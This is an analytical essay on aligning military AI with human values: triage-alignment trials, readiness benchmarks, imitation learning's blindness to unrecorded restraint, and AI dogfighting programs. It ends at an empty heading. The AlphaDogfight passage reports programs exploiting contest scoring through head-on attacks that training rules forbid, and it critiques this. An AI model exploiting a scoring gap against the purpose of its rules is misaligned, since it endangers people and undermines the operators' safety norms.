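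Kitware dates the start of the program's second phase to April 2025. That phase aimed to balance several attributes at once and to raise the preference for aligned machines from 60% to 85%. The slides are undated but report both, so they are probably later than that. *A Proof-of-Concept Validation of Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes for Trustworthy AI* (Summerville, Marti and colleagues, 2025) is a four-page conference paper on the approach. A journal article, probably from the same program, appeared online that October with its finding as its title, *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025).

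A medic might answer a written question one way and act differently among screaming patients. The researchers therefore also put people in virtual reality, where they could move around and treat casualties in any order. McVay and colleagues report that the written answers predicted treatment order, evacuation decisions and responses to a threat, among other things. They don't report effect sizes, so it is unclear how strong the predictions were.

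British researchers ran similar trials at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025, according to the UK government's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* (2026). Participants judged whether they would delegate to a "medic" and learned only afterwards that it was an AI. The announcement gives no results.

The program's second phase also covers cybersecurity and aims to delegate decisions without a human supervising each one. The current program page, DARPA's *In the Moment*, describes the goal as aligning "super intelligence" to individual people, though the models named in the slides are Mistral and DeepSeek.

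### Trust is not correctness

In *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, Turek (2024) defines trust as willingness to delegate a difficult decision. People can be willing to delegate to a machine that is wrong, particularly if it makes the same mistakes they do.

In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) gave simulated triage cases to 263 civilians with no medical training. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the AI's decision matched the participant's own, even though an untrained person's agreement is almost no evidence that a casualty is getting the right treatment. Explanations helped most when participants already agreed with the AI.

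Willingness to delegate is still worth measuring because medics won't use a machine they distrust, but it is only part of the case for delegating. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that the decision should also depend on how accurate the machine's beliefs are and what it can do. A machine with slightly different priorities that is much better at detecting internal bleeding might save more people, by the medic's own standards, than a perfect copy of him.

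The designer also has to choose a medic whose decisions are worth copying, because In the Moment can match a machine to a bad medic as easily as to a good one.

### Four numbers

Scores based on a few answers are unreliable. Cohn and colleagues estimated that they needed 30 to 50 probes per person in each scenario, but used about 12 per attribute in the first test and six in the next. Suppose, for simplicity, that each probe has two answers and a medic chooses to save the larger number of people 70% of the time. With six probes, there is about a one in four chance that he will do so three times or fewer and appear to have no preference or the opposite one. With 40, the chance of a similar mistake is below 1%.

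A score also leaves out a person's reasons, and more probes would not solve this problem. A similar test of the sergeant by the canal who did not fire at the man with the pipe might record his patience as 0.8 but not that the canal bank gave his men cover. A machine with the same score might therefore wait just as long in the open.

Cohn and colleagues allow for context to some extent. They write that a medic who wants to save as many people as possible may turn to the worst injured once he has saved enough others, without any change in his underlying value. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a choice that goes against someone's score can count as the same value in a different setting. Researchers therefore need to specify beforehand which settings will reverse a person's choices. Interviews about real incidents are meant to identify those settings.

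In the Moment asks people to make decisions, which should reveal more than general interviews, which did not help GPT-5 predict people's choices. A researcher could also give a soldier the probes and then ask him about each choice that did not fit the pattern of his other choices.

### When a faithful copy is unlawful

Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention, which protects wounded and sick members of armed forces, allows only urgent medical reasons to determine who gets treated first. It also forbids disadvantaging anyone because of nationality.

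Suppose a medic has two patients, a friend with a broken leg and an enemy soldier bleeding from an artery. The law requires him to treat the enemy first. If he has a high affiliation focus, he may treat his friend first, and a machine set to copy him may do the same. The machine would get a high alignment score for matching his choice, even though that choice breaks the law, and a more accurate copy would break the law more reliably.

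The British trial included questions about affiliation only for patients with comparable injuries. Medical need doesn't favour either patient then, so a medic's preference for their own regiment may do little harm. But the resulting score doesn't show that the preference was tested only under that condition. If designers apply the score when one patient is much worse off, a preference the medic would have used only to break a tie could determine which patient dies.

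Merit focus raises the same problem when the less deserving patient is a badly wounded enemy. The other two attributes mostly don't, because a medic who takes cover is protecting himself rather than ranking his patients by who they are, and a medic who searches for more casualties may find someone in greater need.

The researchers have good reason to study affiliation and merit, since they need attributes on which people differ, and measuring a bias does not commit anyone to building it into a machine. But a machine for real use would need to check first which options are legal, then use the person's score only to choose among those. Arkin's ethical governor also applies its prohibitions first.

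### One person's values or one standard

The designers fit the machine to one person's choices because experts disagree. If some medics would search for more casualties and others would stay, an average would match nobody, and a majority vote would produce a machine that the minority thinks is wrong. A medic who delegates to a machine fitted to his own priorities at least knows roughly what it will do.

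However, disagreement among experts does not show that every answer is acceptable. Some medics may be biased or mistaken, and the law rules out some of their answers. The patient also has an interest in the decision. He did not choose the medic, and might reasonably object if his chances depended on whose profile the machine was using that day.

The alternative is to set one standard openly. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) bases an emergency triage decision on the probability that the patient needs urgent care and the ratio of how bad the two possible mistakes are. The calculation is the same as for the captain facing the F-4s. If missing an emergency is nine times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the system should refer anyone with more than a 10% chance of needing emergency care. The paper tests language models with such ratios stated in plain words, and also works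 out the ratio implied by each model's choices when none was given. Doctors, patients and officials could argue about whether nine is right much more easily than they could argue about a personality profile. But a bad ratio would affect every patient, not just the patients of one medic with bad judgment.

It would be sensible to use one standard for choices that decide which patient is harmed, and to allow individual settings where the person delegating to the machine bears most of the harm. A medic could reasonably set how much danger he will accept himself, but he has much less right to set how much a stranger's life counts against a friend's.

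### From triage to targeting

Cohn and colleagues say their methods apply to rules of engagement, among other fields, because decisions about engagement also involve ambiguity, time pressure and high stakes. They have not tested this, and there are reasons to doubt that the methods would transfer easily.

A triage scenario can specify how badly each patient is hurt, but a soldier usually has to work out what is going on. If the scenario does not specify whether a man by the road is burying a bomb, the soldier's choice depends both on his values and on what he believes the man is doing.

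Suppose two soldiers both hold fire on the man. One thinks there is a 10% chance that he is planting a bomb, and regards shooting a farmer and sparing a bomber as equally bad. The other puts the chance at 40% but thinks shooting a farmer is twice as bad as sparing a bomber. A test that recorded only their choices would not distinguish them. If both became 60% sure that the man was planting a bomb, the first would fire, because his threshold is 50%, and the second would not, because his is 67%. A researcher could tell them apart by varying the evidence and asking each soldier for his probability as well as his choice.

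Medics choose among people they are trying to help, and the wounded seldom benefit from misleading them. In combat, an enemy who learned that a machine had a high affiliation score could dress like friendly forces. Probes that offered only a choice between two people to shoot would not measure restraint, so the options would have to include waiting, warning and moving to cover.

### ASIMOV and the scoring of readiness

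A second DARPA program, Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV), focuses on testing autonomous systems instead of copying people. It develops benchmarks for how ethically difficult a task is and how ready a system is to perform it. A robotics benchmark also called ASIMOV is a separate project.

*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) describes a DARPA-funded benchmark that scores these two things. The benchmark is probably part of In the Moment, though the paper does not name the program. The team comes from Kitware, which also builds machines for In the Moment, and from the University of Pennsylvania, Texas A&M University, Duality Robotics and Charles River Analytics.

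They start with the principles that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They break these down into 43 testable attributes and then into 135 things a simulator can record, such as whether a drone detected a certain vehicle. A language model turns a written description of a mission into settings for the simulator, which can run thousands of variations.

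Each recorded item has a table of factors that make it harder. The example table for detecting vehicles from a drone lists rain, fog, altitude and hours from noon, with a rating for each on a scale up to 100. A test's difficulty is the lowest of its ratings. In one example, light rain is rated 20 and every other factor is rated higher, so passing the test earns a 20.

The rule is meant to stop a system from getting credit for conditions it did not face, but it can also make a system that failed a hard test seem to have failed an easy one. A drone flying at 6,000 metres through the heaviest rain and fog in the table would get a difficulty of only 10 if it flew at noon, because noon rates 10.

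Failing an item can also raise a system's readiness score. In a worked example, a system passes three items of difficulty 30, 80 and 50, and its score is the lowest of these, 30. In the next run it fails the easiest item, which drops out of the calculation, and its score rises to 50. A separate confidence figure falls from 100% to 67%, so a reader who looks at both figures will notice the failure, but a commander who saw only the readiness score would think the second run had gone better.

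Diller and colleagues tried the benchmark on a simulated quadcopter that searched for targets such as a mobile radar in 215 configurations of the scene. The quadcopter recognised vehicles, enemies and bystanders well and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets when civilians were close to them, even in tests rated as easy. The researchers concluded that nobody should use it where bystanders are likely.

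This result is useful because the drone would have passed a test of mission success alone. It also separates recognising civilians from acting on that recognition, and the drone mostly failed at the second. Diller and colleagues list detection confidence, several viewpoints and consistent labels as the conditions for engaging a target, and none of these concerns who is standing next to the target.

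Whoever fills in the tables decides what counts as difficult. In Arkin's scoring scheme, a military lawyer defines the legal minimum, but here the end-user can change the ratings. Diller and colleagues acknowledge that building the breakdown takes a lot of work from people who know both robotics and the relevant field. They do not describe interviewing soldiers for it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* argues more generally that benchmarks cannot settle what counts as lawful military action or who is morally responsible for it.

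The factors in the example table describe what makes it hard to see, but they don't cover what makes a decision hard. The girl with the goats walked around the snipers in daylight, close enough for them to hear her radio, so her case would have counted as easy in a table like this. Soldiers who have faced such a decision could suggest other factors, such as whether a lawful target is a child, or whether letting her go would expose the team. Someone would then have to give each factor a number.

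## Learning from recorded decisions when holding fire goes unrecorded

Designers could avoid choosing such numbers by training a machine on what soldiers did on real patrols. This approach, imitation learning, needs no questionnaires or written rules. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that experts can sometimes demonstrate a task more easily or safely than they can program it. But restraint is hard to learn this way because shootings are reported, while there is usually no record of a soldier who could have fired and didn't.

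### Copying actions and inferring goals

The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning. Engineers collect examples of a situation, *s*, and the action someone took in it, *a*. They then adjust a program until it makes the recorded actions as probable as possible:

maximise Σ log π(*a* | *s*)

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the program takes action *a* in situation *s*. If soldiers fired in three out of ten situations that look identical to the program, the best-fitting program fires 30% of the time in those situations.

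A cloned program may behave badly in situations the examples don't cover. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) describes a remedy called DAgger. Engineers let the program act, ask the expert what he would have done in any unfamiliar situation it gets into, and retrain it on his answers.

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out what the person wanted. It looks for a reward function, which gives every action in every situation a score, such that the recorded actions would be good ways to earn a high score. Engineers often write the score as a weighted sum:

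*R*(*s*, *a*) = *w*₁φ₁(*s*, *a*) + … + *w*ₖφₖ(*s*, *a*)

Each φ is 1 if some feature is present and 0 if it isn't, such as "a harmless person dies" or "the patrol stays hidden". Each *w* is how much that feature matters to the person. *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies the method to hackers, combines this sum with Bayes' rule:

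*P*(*R* | record) ∝ *P*(record | *R*) × *P*(*R*)

A program with an accurate model of what soldiers valued could work out what to do in a place none of them had seen. But many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, if every action scores zero, anything a person does earns the highest possible score.

Both methods also assume that the people whose decisions were recorded are worth copying. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) defines imitation learning as having a program imitate "proficient agents", but soldiers' error rates show that a service record doesn't establish proficiency.

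### A hundred vehicles

Suppose soldiers on a road meet 100 vehicles that look threatening. They fire on 10 and hold fire on 90. All 10 shootings produce reports, but the soldiers write up only 9 of the holds. The record then shows them firing in 10 of 19 cases, or 53%, when the true rate is 10%.

A program trained to imitate the decisions in this record would shoot at about 53 of the next 100 vehicles. If it always took the likelier action, it would shoot at all of them, whereas the same program trained on a complete record would shoot at none. Inverse reinforcement learning would also go wrong, by greatly underestimating how much the soldiers cared about the drivers.

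If the designer knows that soldiers write up one hold in ten, she can count each recorded hold ten times, which brings the rate back to 10%. But this works only if the nine recorded holds are typical, and they probably aren't. A soldier is more likely to report a car that nearly made him fire than one that briefly worried him. The table shows what happens if all nine reports concern fast vehicles.

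| Vehicles | Shot | Held | Holds written up | True firing rate | Rate in the record | Rate with each hold counted ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 fast | 8 | 12 | 9 | 40% | 47% | 8% |
| 80 slow | 2 | 78 | 0 | 2.5% | 100% | 100% |
| All 100 | 10 | 90 | 9 | 10% | 53% | 10% |

The correction gets the overall rate exactly right, but a program trained on the corrected record would spare most of the fast vehicles and shoot at all the slow ones. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains why this happens. Such corrections assume that every kind of case has some chance of entering the data, but some cases are so easy that people always decide them the same way, and those cases may never be recorded. A machine is therefore least likely to learn to hold fire in the cases where soldiers find that decision easiest.

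### Outcomes that nobody sees

Even a complete record of decisions would lack some of their outcomes. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes this gap in bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant will fail to appear only if the judge releases him. Similarly, if soldiers shoot a driver, nobody learns what he would have done, although a search of the car may turn up a bomb. Courts at least record every decision, whereas armies' records lack many decisions as well as outcomes.

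In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering this problem while working for a company that made small loans. He could easily check a program's decision to refuse a loan that the company's loan officers had made, because he could see whether the borrower repaid, but he could not check its decision to approve a loan the officers had refused, because that loan was never made.

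By the same logic, a complete record would make it fairly easy to catch a machine that was more aggressive than the soldiers, since it would fire on cars that they had let past without trouble. Real records mostly leave these cases out. Showing that a less aggressive machine was safe would be harder. Suppose a machine would have spared four of the ten vehicles that the soldiers shot at, and made the same choice as they did about the other 96. Unless searches showed whether those four drivers were attackers, anywhere from none to all four might have attacked, and the record could not narrow this range without further assumptions.

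A repaid loan shows that the loan officer was right to approve it, but a car that drives past quietly may still have held a bomb. If a designer labels every such car "harmless", most of the labels will be correct, but some of the most important ones will be wrong.

Statisticians have found partial ways to work around the missing outcomes. Lakkaraju and colleagues start with the defendants released by the most lenient judges, because the court knows what most of them did. A program then picks which of these defendants it would have detained, until its detention rate matches that of a stricter judge. The researchers compare how often the remaining defendants and those released by the stricter judge fail to appear. An army could do this with the unit that holds fire most often, provided its units met similar vehicles and that unit recorded its decisions to hold fire.

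*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes an experiment in which people make every decision but see a program's advice in only some cases, chosen at random. D'Amour explains that such a trial can measure whether the advice improves people's decisions, but can only bound how well the program would do alone. An army could run one without letting a machine fire. The method assumes that a decision in one case doesn't affect the outcome of another, but drivers who hear about a morning shooting may approach the checkpoint differently in the afternoon.

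More recent work still requires assumptions. For some error measures, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives only a range of answers if the decision-maker can see things that the record omits. A single answer requires assuming that, among cases that look alike in the data, chance alone determines which outcomes are missing. That assumption would be false if a gunner could see the driver's face and the record did not describe it.

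Agreement among experts can also substitute for missing outcomes. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) treats decisions that experts make consistently as if they were correct. In simulations with missing outcomes, this method beat the alternatives in every case except its known failure mode. It could teach a machine to spare a school bus even if nobody ever checked the bus for bombs, but it would also teach the machine any mistake that nearly all soldiers make.

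### Values and mistakes

Even when a soldier's holding fire is logged, an entry of only "did not fire" does not show whether the reason was mercy, fear, orders or a blocked shot. Marshall grouped his non-firers together in the same way.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that more observation alone cannot solve this. They describe a person as a reward function, *R*, plus a planner, *p*, which turns what he wants into what he does and includes all his biases and mistakes. His behaviour is then:

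π = *p*(*R*)

An observer sees only the behaviour, π, and for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Suppose a soldier always lets shepherds go. He may want them to live and act sensibly on that wish. He may want them dead but always choose the action that serves this wish worst. Or he may want nothing and let them go out of fixed habit. All three explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so even a perfect record of everything he would ever do could not show which is true.

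The second explanation is absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a program can't reject it by preferring simpler explanations. Reversing both the goal and the planner takes hardly any extra code, so an explanation in which the soldier wants shepherds dead is about as simple as one in which he wants them to live. An explanation in which he has no goals is probably simpler than either, because it doesn't have to account for human biases. The argument depends on measuring simplicity in a reasonable programming language, and their claim that true explanations are complicated is a conjecture.

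One of their examples is less absurd. Alice has a very strong poker hand, but Bob is betting confidently, and she stays in. She may want to win money and believe, based on her cards, that she will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that he will. These opposite goals lead to the same choice, but an observer who could inspect her reasoning might be able to tell which one she had.

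Interviews are one way to inspect a soldier's reasoning, though *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) warns that people may not report their preferences honestly.

Designers therefore have to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or what counts as acting reasonably. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people choose better actions more often and make random slips:

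*P*(*a* | *s*) ∝ e^*Q*(*s*, *a*)

*Q* is the total reward the person can expect after taking the action. Assuming that mistakes are random leads to wrong results when they follow a pattern. If a soldier regularly shoots farmers at dusk because he mistakes their shovels for rifles, the program will assign a high reward to shooting farmers at dusk.

Other assumptions would suit soldiers better. A designer could assume that nobody in the record wanted to kill a person he believed was harmless, and so treat the killing of any harmless person as a mistake about the facts. She could give more weight to decisions soldiers had time to think about. Or she could count a shot as a mistake if the soldier regretted it once he knew who the person was. These assumptions are sensible, but she can't confirm them from the record, and each will sometimes be false. For example, a soldier may regret a shot only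 because of the inquiry that followed.

Behaviour cloning avoids the problem because it copies what people did without inferring their reasons, but it also copies their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann's result matters most for machines meant to do better than soldiers or to work in unfamiliar places. They call it "no reason for despair" and hope that a few assumptions plus enough data will be sufficient.

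### Inferring rules from what people avoid

One group of methods looks for missing actions. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) start with a known goal and work out how people would pursue it if nothing were off limits. They assume that the probability of a path is proportional to e^*R*(path), so paths with a higher reward *R* are more likely. Then they look for the ban that rules out the most expected behaviour without ruling out anything people actually did.

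For instance, a reconnaissance team that cared only about staying hidden might shoot 30% of the shepherds who stumbled on it. Without a rule against shooting them, the chance that the team would shoot no one in 20 recorded encounters is 0.7²⁰, or less than one in a thousand. But near a crowded market, the same team might shoot only 1% of the people it met, because the noise of a shot would give it away. The chance that it would shoot no one in 20 encounters is then 82%, even without a rule. The method can therefore recover a rule only where soldiers often have a reason to break it.

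The same thing happened in Scobee and Sastry's tests. On a simulated nine-by-nine grid, their program correctly inferred several bans from 100 journeys. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal was on the right and few journeys would have gone that way even without the ban. Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The program detected the obstacle, though not all the squares it covered, and inferred three bans that didn't exist.

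To learn the volunteers' goal, Scobee and Sastry first recorded people crossing the floor without the obstacle. There is no equivalent recording of soldiers fighting without restraint, so a designer would have to guess how they would act. The method also requires every example to obey the ban, so one example of a soldier shooting a shepherd would stop the program from learning to spare shepherds. Scobee and Sastry also count a speed limit and a weak engine as the same kind of constraint on a car, so a program using their method would not distinguish a soldier who held fire out of mercy from one whose rifle jammed.

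Later versions relax some of these conditions. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) allows for actions with uncertain results and estimates how much risk the person tolerates. That would suit soldiers, who seldom know who is about to attack. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses experts' behaviour on several tasks to work out which states a machine should avoid, but still assumes the goal is known.

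### Reading preferences from what is still standing

Restraint sometimes leaves physical traces even if nobody reports it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, use the example of a robot that has to cross a room with a vase in the middle. Its owner, Alice, has told it where to go but hasn't told it to avoid the vase. She has been walking around the room and the vase is still intact, so the robot can infer that she cares about it. The program simulates how Alice would have behaved under different possible goals and gives more weight to those that would probably have left the room as it is.

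The program behaved as intended in five of six tests in small simulated worlds. In one, it inferred from apples in a basket that it should pick more. It failed when the vase stood somewhere Alice had no reason to go. An intact vase there was no evidence of her wishes, so the robot walked over it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they gave the program unrealistic help, including complete knowledge of how each world worked and a list of what might matter.

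If a mosque is still standing after months of patrols and gunfights around it, a machine could use this method to learn that soldiers avoid damaging it. An intact mosque that no patrol went near would not be evidence of this. The method might also lead a machine to conclude wrongly that soldiers wanted to get rid of a house they had destroyed while defending themselves. In another of the tests, a battery was gone from the room because Alice had used it to run a toy train, and the program inferred both that she wanted the train to run and that she didn't want batteries.

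Learning from recorded decisions would reveal very little about when soldiers spare people, because decisions to hold fire go unrecorded. For example, a shepherd's survival doesn't show whether a sniper decided not to shoot him or never saw him.

### Recording held fire

The most direct remedy is to keep better records. The table lists four ways to do this and the restraint that each could capture.

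| Method | What it could recover | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Logging aborted engagements | Shots that soldiers called off after aiming, warning someone or asking permission to fire | People nobody thought of shooting |
| Video and sensors on weapons | How long soldiers waited and what happened meanwhile, including holds they forgot | Their reasons, and anything outside the picture |
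| Debriefs after quiet patrols | Doubts, mercy and reasons for waiting | Options that never occurred to them, or that they want to hide |
| Staged encounters | Decisions about people whom the designers know to be harmless or hostile | Reluctance that depends on someone really dying |

A log of decisions not to fire needs to define a chance to fire. "Somebody aimed at a person" is clear enough for a tired soldier to apply, and the form could list a few reasons for not firing, such as an order, a blocked shot or a belief that the person was harmless. The Iraq war logs contain thousands of incidents in which nobody died, but they probably leave out cases such as a car that slowed down when a soldier waved. A soldier who has to fill in a form whenever he aims and doesn't fire may stop reporting it, or wait longer before he aims.

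Cameras let reviewers choose cases at random. In the example of the hundred vehicles, they could watch a random tenth of the holds, or nine, instead of relying on the nine that soldiers wrote up. They would find about one fast vehicle and eight slow ones. Counting each hold ten times gives firing rates of 44% for fast vehicles and 2.4% for slow ones, close to the true rates of 40% and 2.5%. With so few fast vehicles, though, their estimated rate would vary a lot between samples.

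A video still wouldn't show what the soldier believed, and a weapon sensor would record nothing for a man who never raised his rifle. A debrief might have captured the snipers' decision to let the girl with the goats go, if someone had asked about everyone they met that day instead of only the people they considered shooting. Holding a debrief after every patrol, including uneventful ones, would also keep dramatic incidents from dominating the record.

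Staged encounters deal with the most problems at once, because the designers create every chance to fire and decide who is hostile. They can also choose encounters that separate competing explanations. If a soldier spares a shepherd, they can rerun the scene with his team in no danger of being heard, to see whether he held fire out of mercy or to avoid being heard. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) similarly proposes that game-playing programs choose interactions that reveal what another player wants instead of passively watching. It also argues that the program doesn't need to recover the player's exact reward, only enough of it to make good decisions later. That is a more realistic aim for soldiers too, but Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains, since the designer still has to assume how a soldier's actions relate to his wishes.

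*Developing a Discrete-Event Simulator of School Shooter Behavior from VR Data* (2026) builds a simulated shooter from recordings of people playing the role in virtual reality. The goal is to train a program to intervene in school shootings, which may take a very large number of trials, and having people play the shooter in every variation would be too slow to be practical. Designers could build simulated soldiers in the same way and run them through thousands of encounters, but those runs would not show how a real soldier would treat a kind of person who never appeared in the original sessions.

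## Doing without experts: air combat learned by self-play

Imitation learning needs human decisions to copy. In reinforcement learning, a program instead tries actions in a simulator and shifts towards those that earn a higher score. In self-play, it practises against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. DARPA and the US Air Force have used this approach to train programs that dogfight, first in simulators and then in real F-16s. The results are the best evidence that a machine can learn a combat skill without experts explaining it.

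### How a program learns to dogfight

Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe a program that a Lockheed Martin team built for a contest between simulated F-16s. Fifty times a second, the program received the position, speed and orientation of both aircraft and moved four controls: ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle. Training adjusted it to

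maximise E[Σ (*r*ₜ + α*H*ₜ)]

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at time *t*, and E is the average over many fights. *H*ₜ measures how varied the program's choices are, and α sets how much that variety counts. Rewarding variety keeps the program experimenting.

In the contest, an aircraft damaged its opponent by keeping it inside a narrow cone in front of its own nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of *d* feet:

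damage per second = (3000 − *d*) / 2500

It therefore did twice as much damage at 500 feet as at 1,750. A fight ended when one aircraft had taken too much damage or dropped below 1,000 feet. If neither happened within five minutes, the fight was a draw.

A beginner rarely gets its opponent into the cone, so it might never earn a reward or learn anything. The team therefore added rewards for intermediate steps, a practice called reward shaping.

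| What the team rewarded or penalised | Part of the contest's own scoring? |
|---|---|
| Pointing the nose at the opponent | No |
| Getting behind the opponent, and not letting it get behind | No |
| Closing in from behind, but not so fast as to overshoot | No |
| Getting the opponent into the cone, and staying out of its cone | Yes |
| Flying below about 1,300 feet | Only below 1,000 feet |
| Getting too close from behind | No |

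Much of this is what an instructor would tell a student pilot. Fighter pilots helped the team design the rewards for one of its three specialised programs, which tried to reach the "control zone" behind an opponent, where the opponent cannot shake off its pursuer. The other two specialised in shooting. A fourth program chose among the three ten times a second. Experts, including a former pilot, watched recordings of the specialised programs fighting, and the team kept adjusting the rewards in response.

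The team's tests suggest that shaping helped. One version of the fourth program earned rewards only for getting into and avoiding gun positions, and over 300 fights it won 91 more than it lost. Two later versions with the same three specialists also earned rewards for pointing and altitude, and they won 119 and 126 more than they lost. The team had also changed the starting positions, so shaping may not explain the whole gain.

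The program's first opponents followed simple scripts. Once it was winning more than half its fights, the team added earlier versions of the program, its own specialists and imitations of rival teams' programs, about thirty opponents in all. The program fought its hardest opponents most often, but none appeared in more than about 12% of fights. This variety made it harder for the program to rely on a trick that worked against only one enemy.

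### AlphaDogfight

Eight teams reached the AlphaDogfight final in August 2020. Heron Systems, a small company, beat Lockheed Martin in the last round, and its program then beat an F-16 pilot, call sign "Banger", 5–0, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). Banger had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16. A Navy squadron commander writing in The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot* counted 15 valid gun attacks by the program and none by the pilot. Lockheed Martin's program also beat a weapons-school graduate 5–0.

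Heron gave its program more practice than any pilot could get. It trained the program for about five weeks against a league of 102 others, using at least four billion training examples, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*.

In the simulator, the programs had the advantage of perfect information about both aircraft, while the pilot had to find his opponent through a virtual-reality headset. But unlike the program, he could change his tactics between fights, and he did not have to endure the forces of a real turn.

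The simulator also left out the decision to fire. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was in the cone, so the programs learned how to get into position to shoot but not when to pull the trigger. Heron's lead developer told Aviation Week that data on this is "really sparse". The only other aircraft in the sky was always an enemy, so the programs didn't learn whether to shoot either.

Heron's program won largely through head-on gun attacks, which US training rules forbid. Two fighters flying straight at each other may collide, and a pilot has about three seconds to aim, fire and get out of the way. Pilots in training must stay at least 500 feet apart and must not fire from more than 135 degrees off the opponent's tail. Col. Dan Javorsek, who ran the project for DARPA, told FlightGlobal that the aircraft "routinely" broke both limits.

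The limits do not apply in war, but Banger said training had made such attacks uncomfortable for him and the program exploited this. Javorsek was pleased, because he wanted to explore tactics the Air Force considers too risky to practise. A program trained on recordings of pilots obeying these rules would have had few head-on attacks to learn from. But the contest's scoring did not penalise near misses, so it gave the program no incentive to learn the purpose of the rules.

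### Putting the rules back

The contest led up to flight tests in DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program (ACE), which aimed to build pilots' trust in such software. The test aircraft was the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, reports 12 AI flights between 1 and 16 December 2022, all against simulated opponents. According to DARPA, four organisations supplied ACE's software, and a safety pilot was on board to take over if anything went wrong.

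In September 2023 the X-62A spent two weeks fighting an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The flights began with defensive flying and built up to nose-to-nose passes, with the aircraft within 2,000 feet of each other. Officials would not disclose who won. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights, and that the team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights.

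Some of this work added safety limits and training rules that the simulated contests had left out. ACE's early programs had not learned to avoid overstressing the aircraft or to follow combat training rules, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). Johns Hopkins APL, a university laboratory, implemented training rules and safety protocols in the software that connected each program to the aircraft. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* gives a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet as a condition for breaking off a fight.

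Col. James Valpiani, who commanded the test pilot school, told reporters that the programs never violated the training rules, which he said "codify the airmen's safety and ethical norms", according to The Debrief. This was an achievement for software that had learned by trial and error. But the only rules anyone has described concern height, distance and angle, which the aircraft can measure. The rules also came from human experience of flying fighters, so the engineers were adding expert knowledge that self-play had not supplied.

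Engineers can also enforce limits with a separate filter that overrides dangerous commands. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports tests of one on the X-62A in September 2024. The filter passed all 14 tests, with a human pilot who at times tried to break the limits. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a filter working with a program trained by reinforcement learning, though only in simulation. Arkin's ethical governor also sits between decision and action, but its limits depend on knowing who is on the ground.

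AI programs that fly real aircraft now also have to work with imperfect information. In April 2026 an AI program used data from an infrared sensor to fly the X-62A towards a live T-38 jet, and Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that AI was flying an F-16 from the ordinary fleet, fitted with a kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. The next stage is combat beyond visual range with several aircraft.

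At that range a pilot cannot check by eye what he is about to shoot, so identification matters much more than in a dogfight. DARPA's announcement describes sensors, flight controls and teams of aircraft, but no method for teaching a program to decline a shot.

### What self-play had to work with

Self-play succeeded because a simulator can score a dogfight automatically and accurately enough. It can calculate where each aircraft is and whether either is pointing at the other, and the goal for both sides is to win. ACE's programs learned by running "billions" of simulations, not from pilots' reports of their engagements, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

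Wins and losses also helped engineers check their own rewards. To give its shooting programs more practice at close quarters, Lockheed Martin's team started their fights with one aircraft already in the other's cone and made both aircraft ten times harder to destroy. The final program tended to break off head-on attacks inside 800 feet to get a better position for the next pass, while Heron's continued the attack. Losing the final gave Pope and colleagues a reason to look for a mistake, and they suspect that the extra toughness had taught their program to value future position over immediate damage.

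A simulator could score part of restraint in this way, because its designer knows who is hostile and can count every harmless person the machine shoots and every attacker it misses. But if she gives a civilian's life too little weight in the score, the machine may still score very well, and no rival program will expose the error by beating it.

### A penalty for harming civilians

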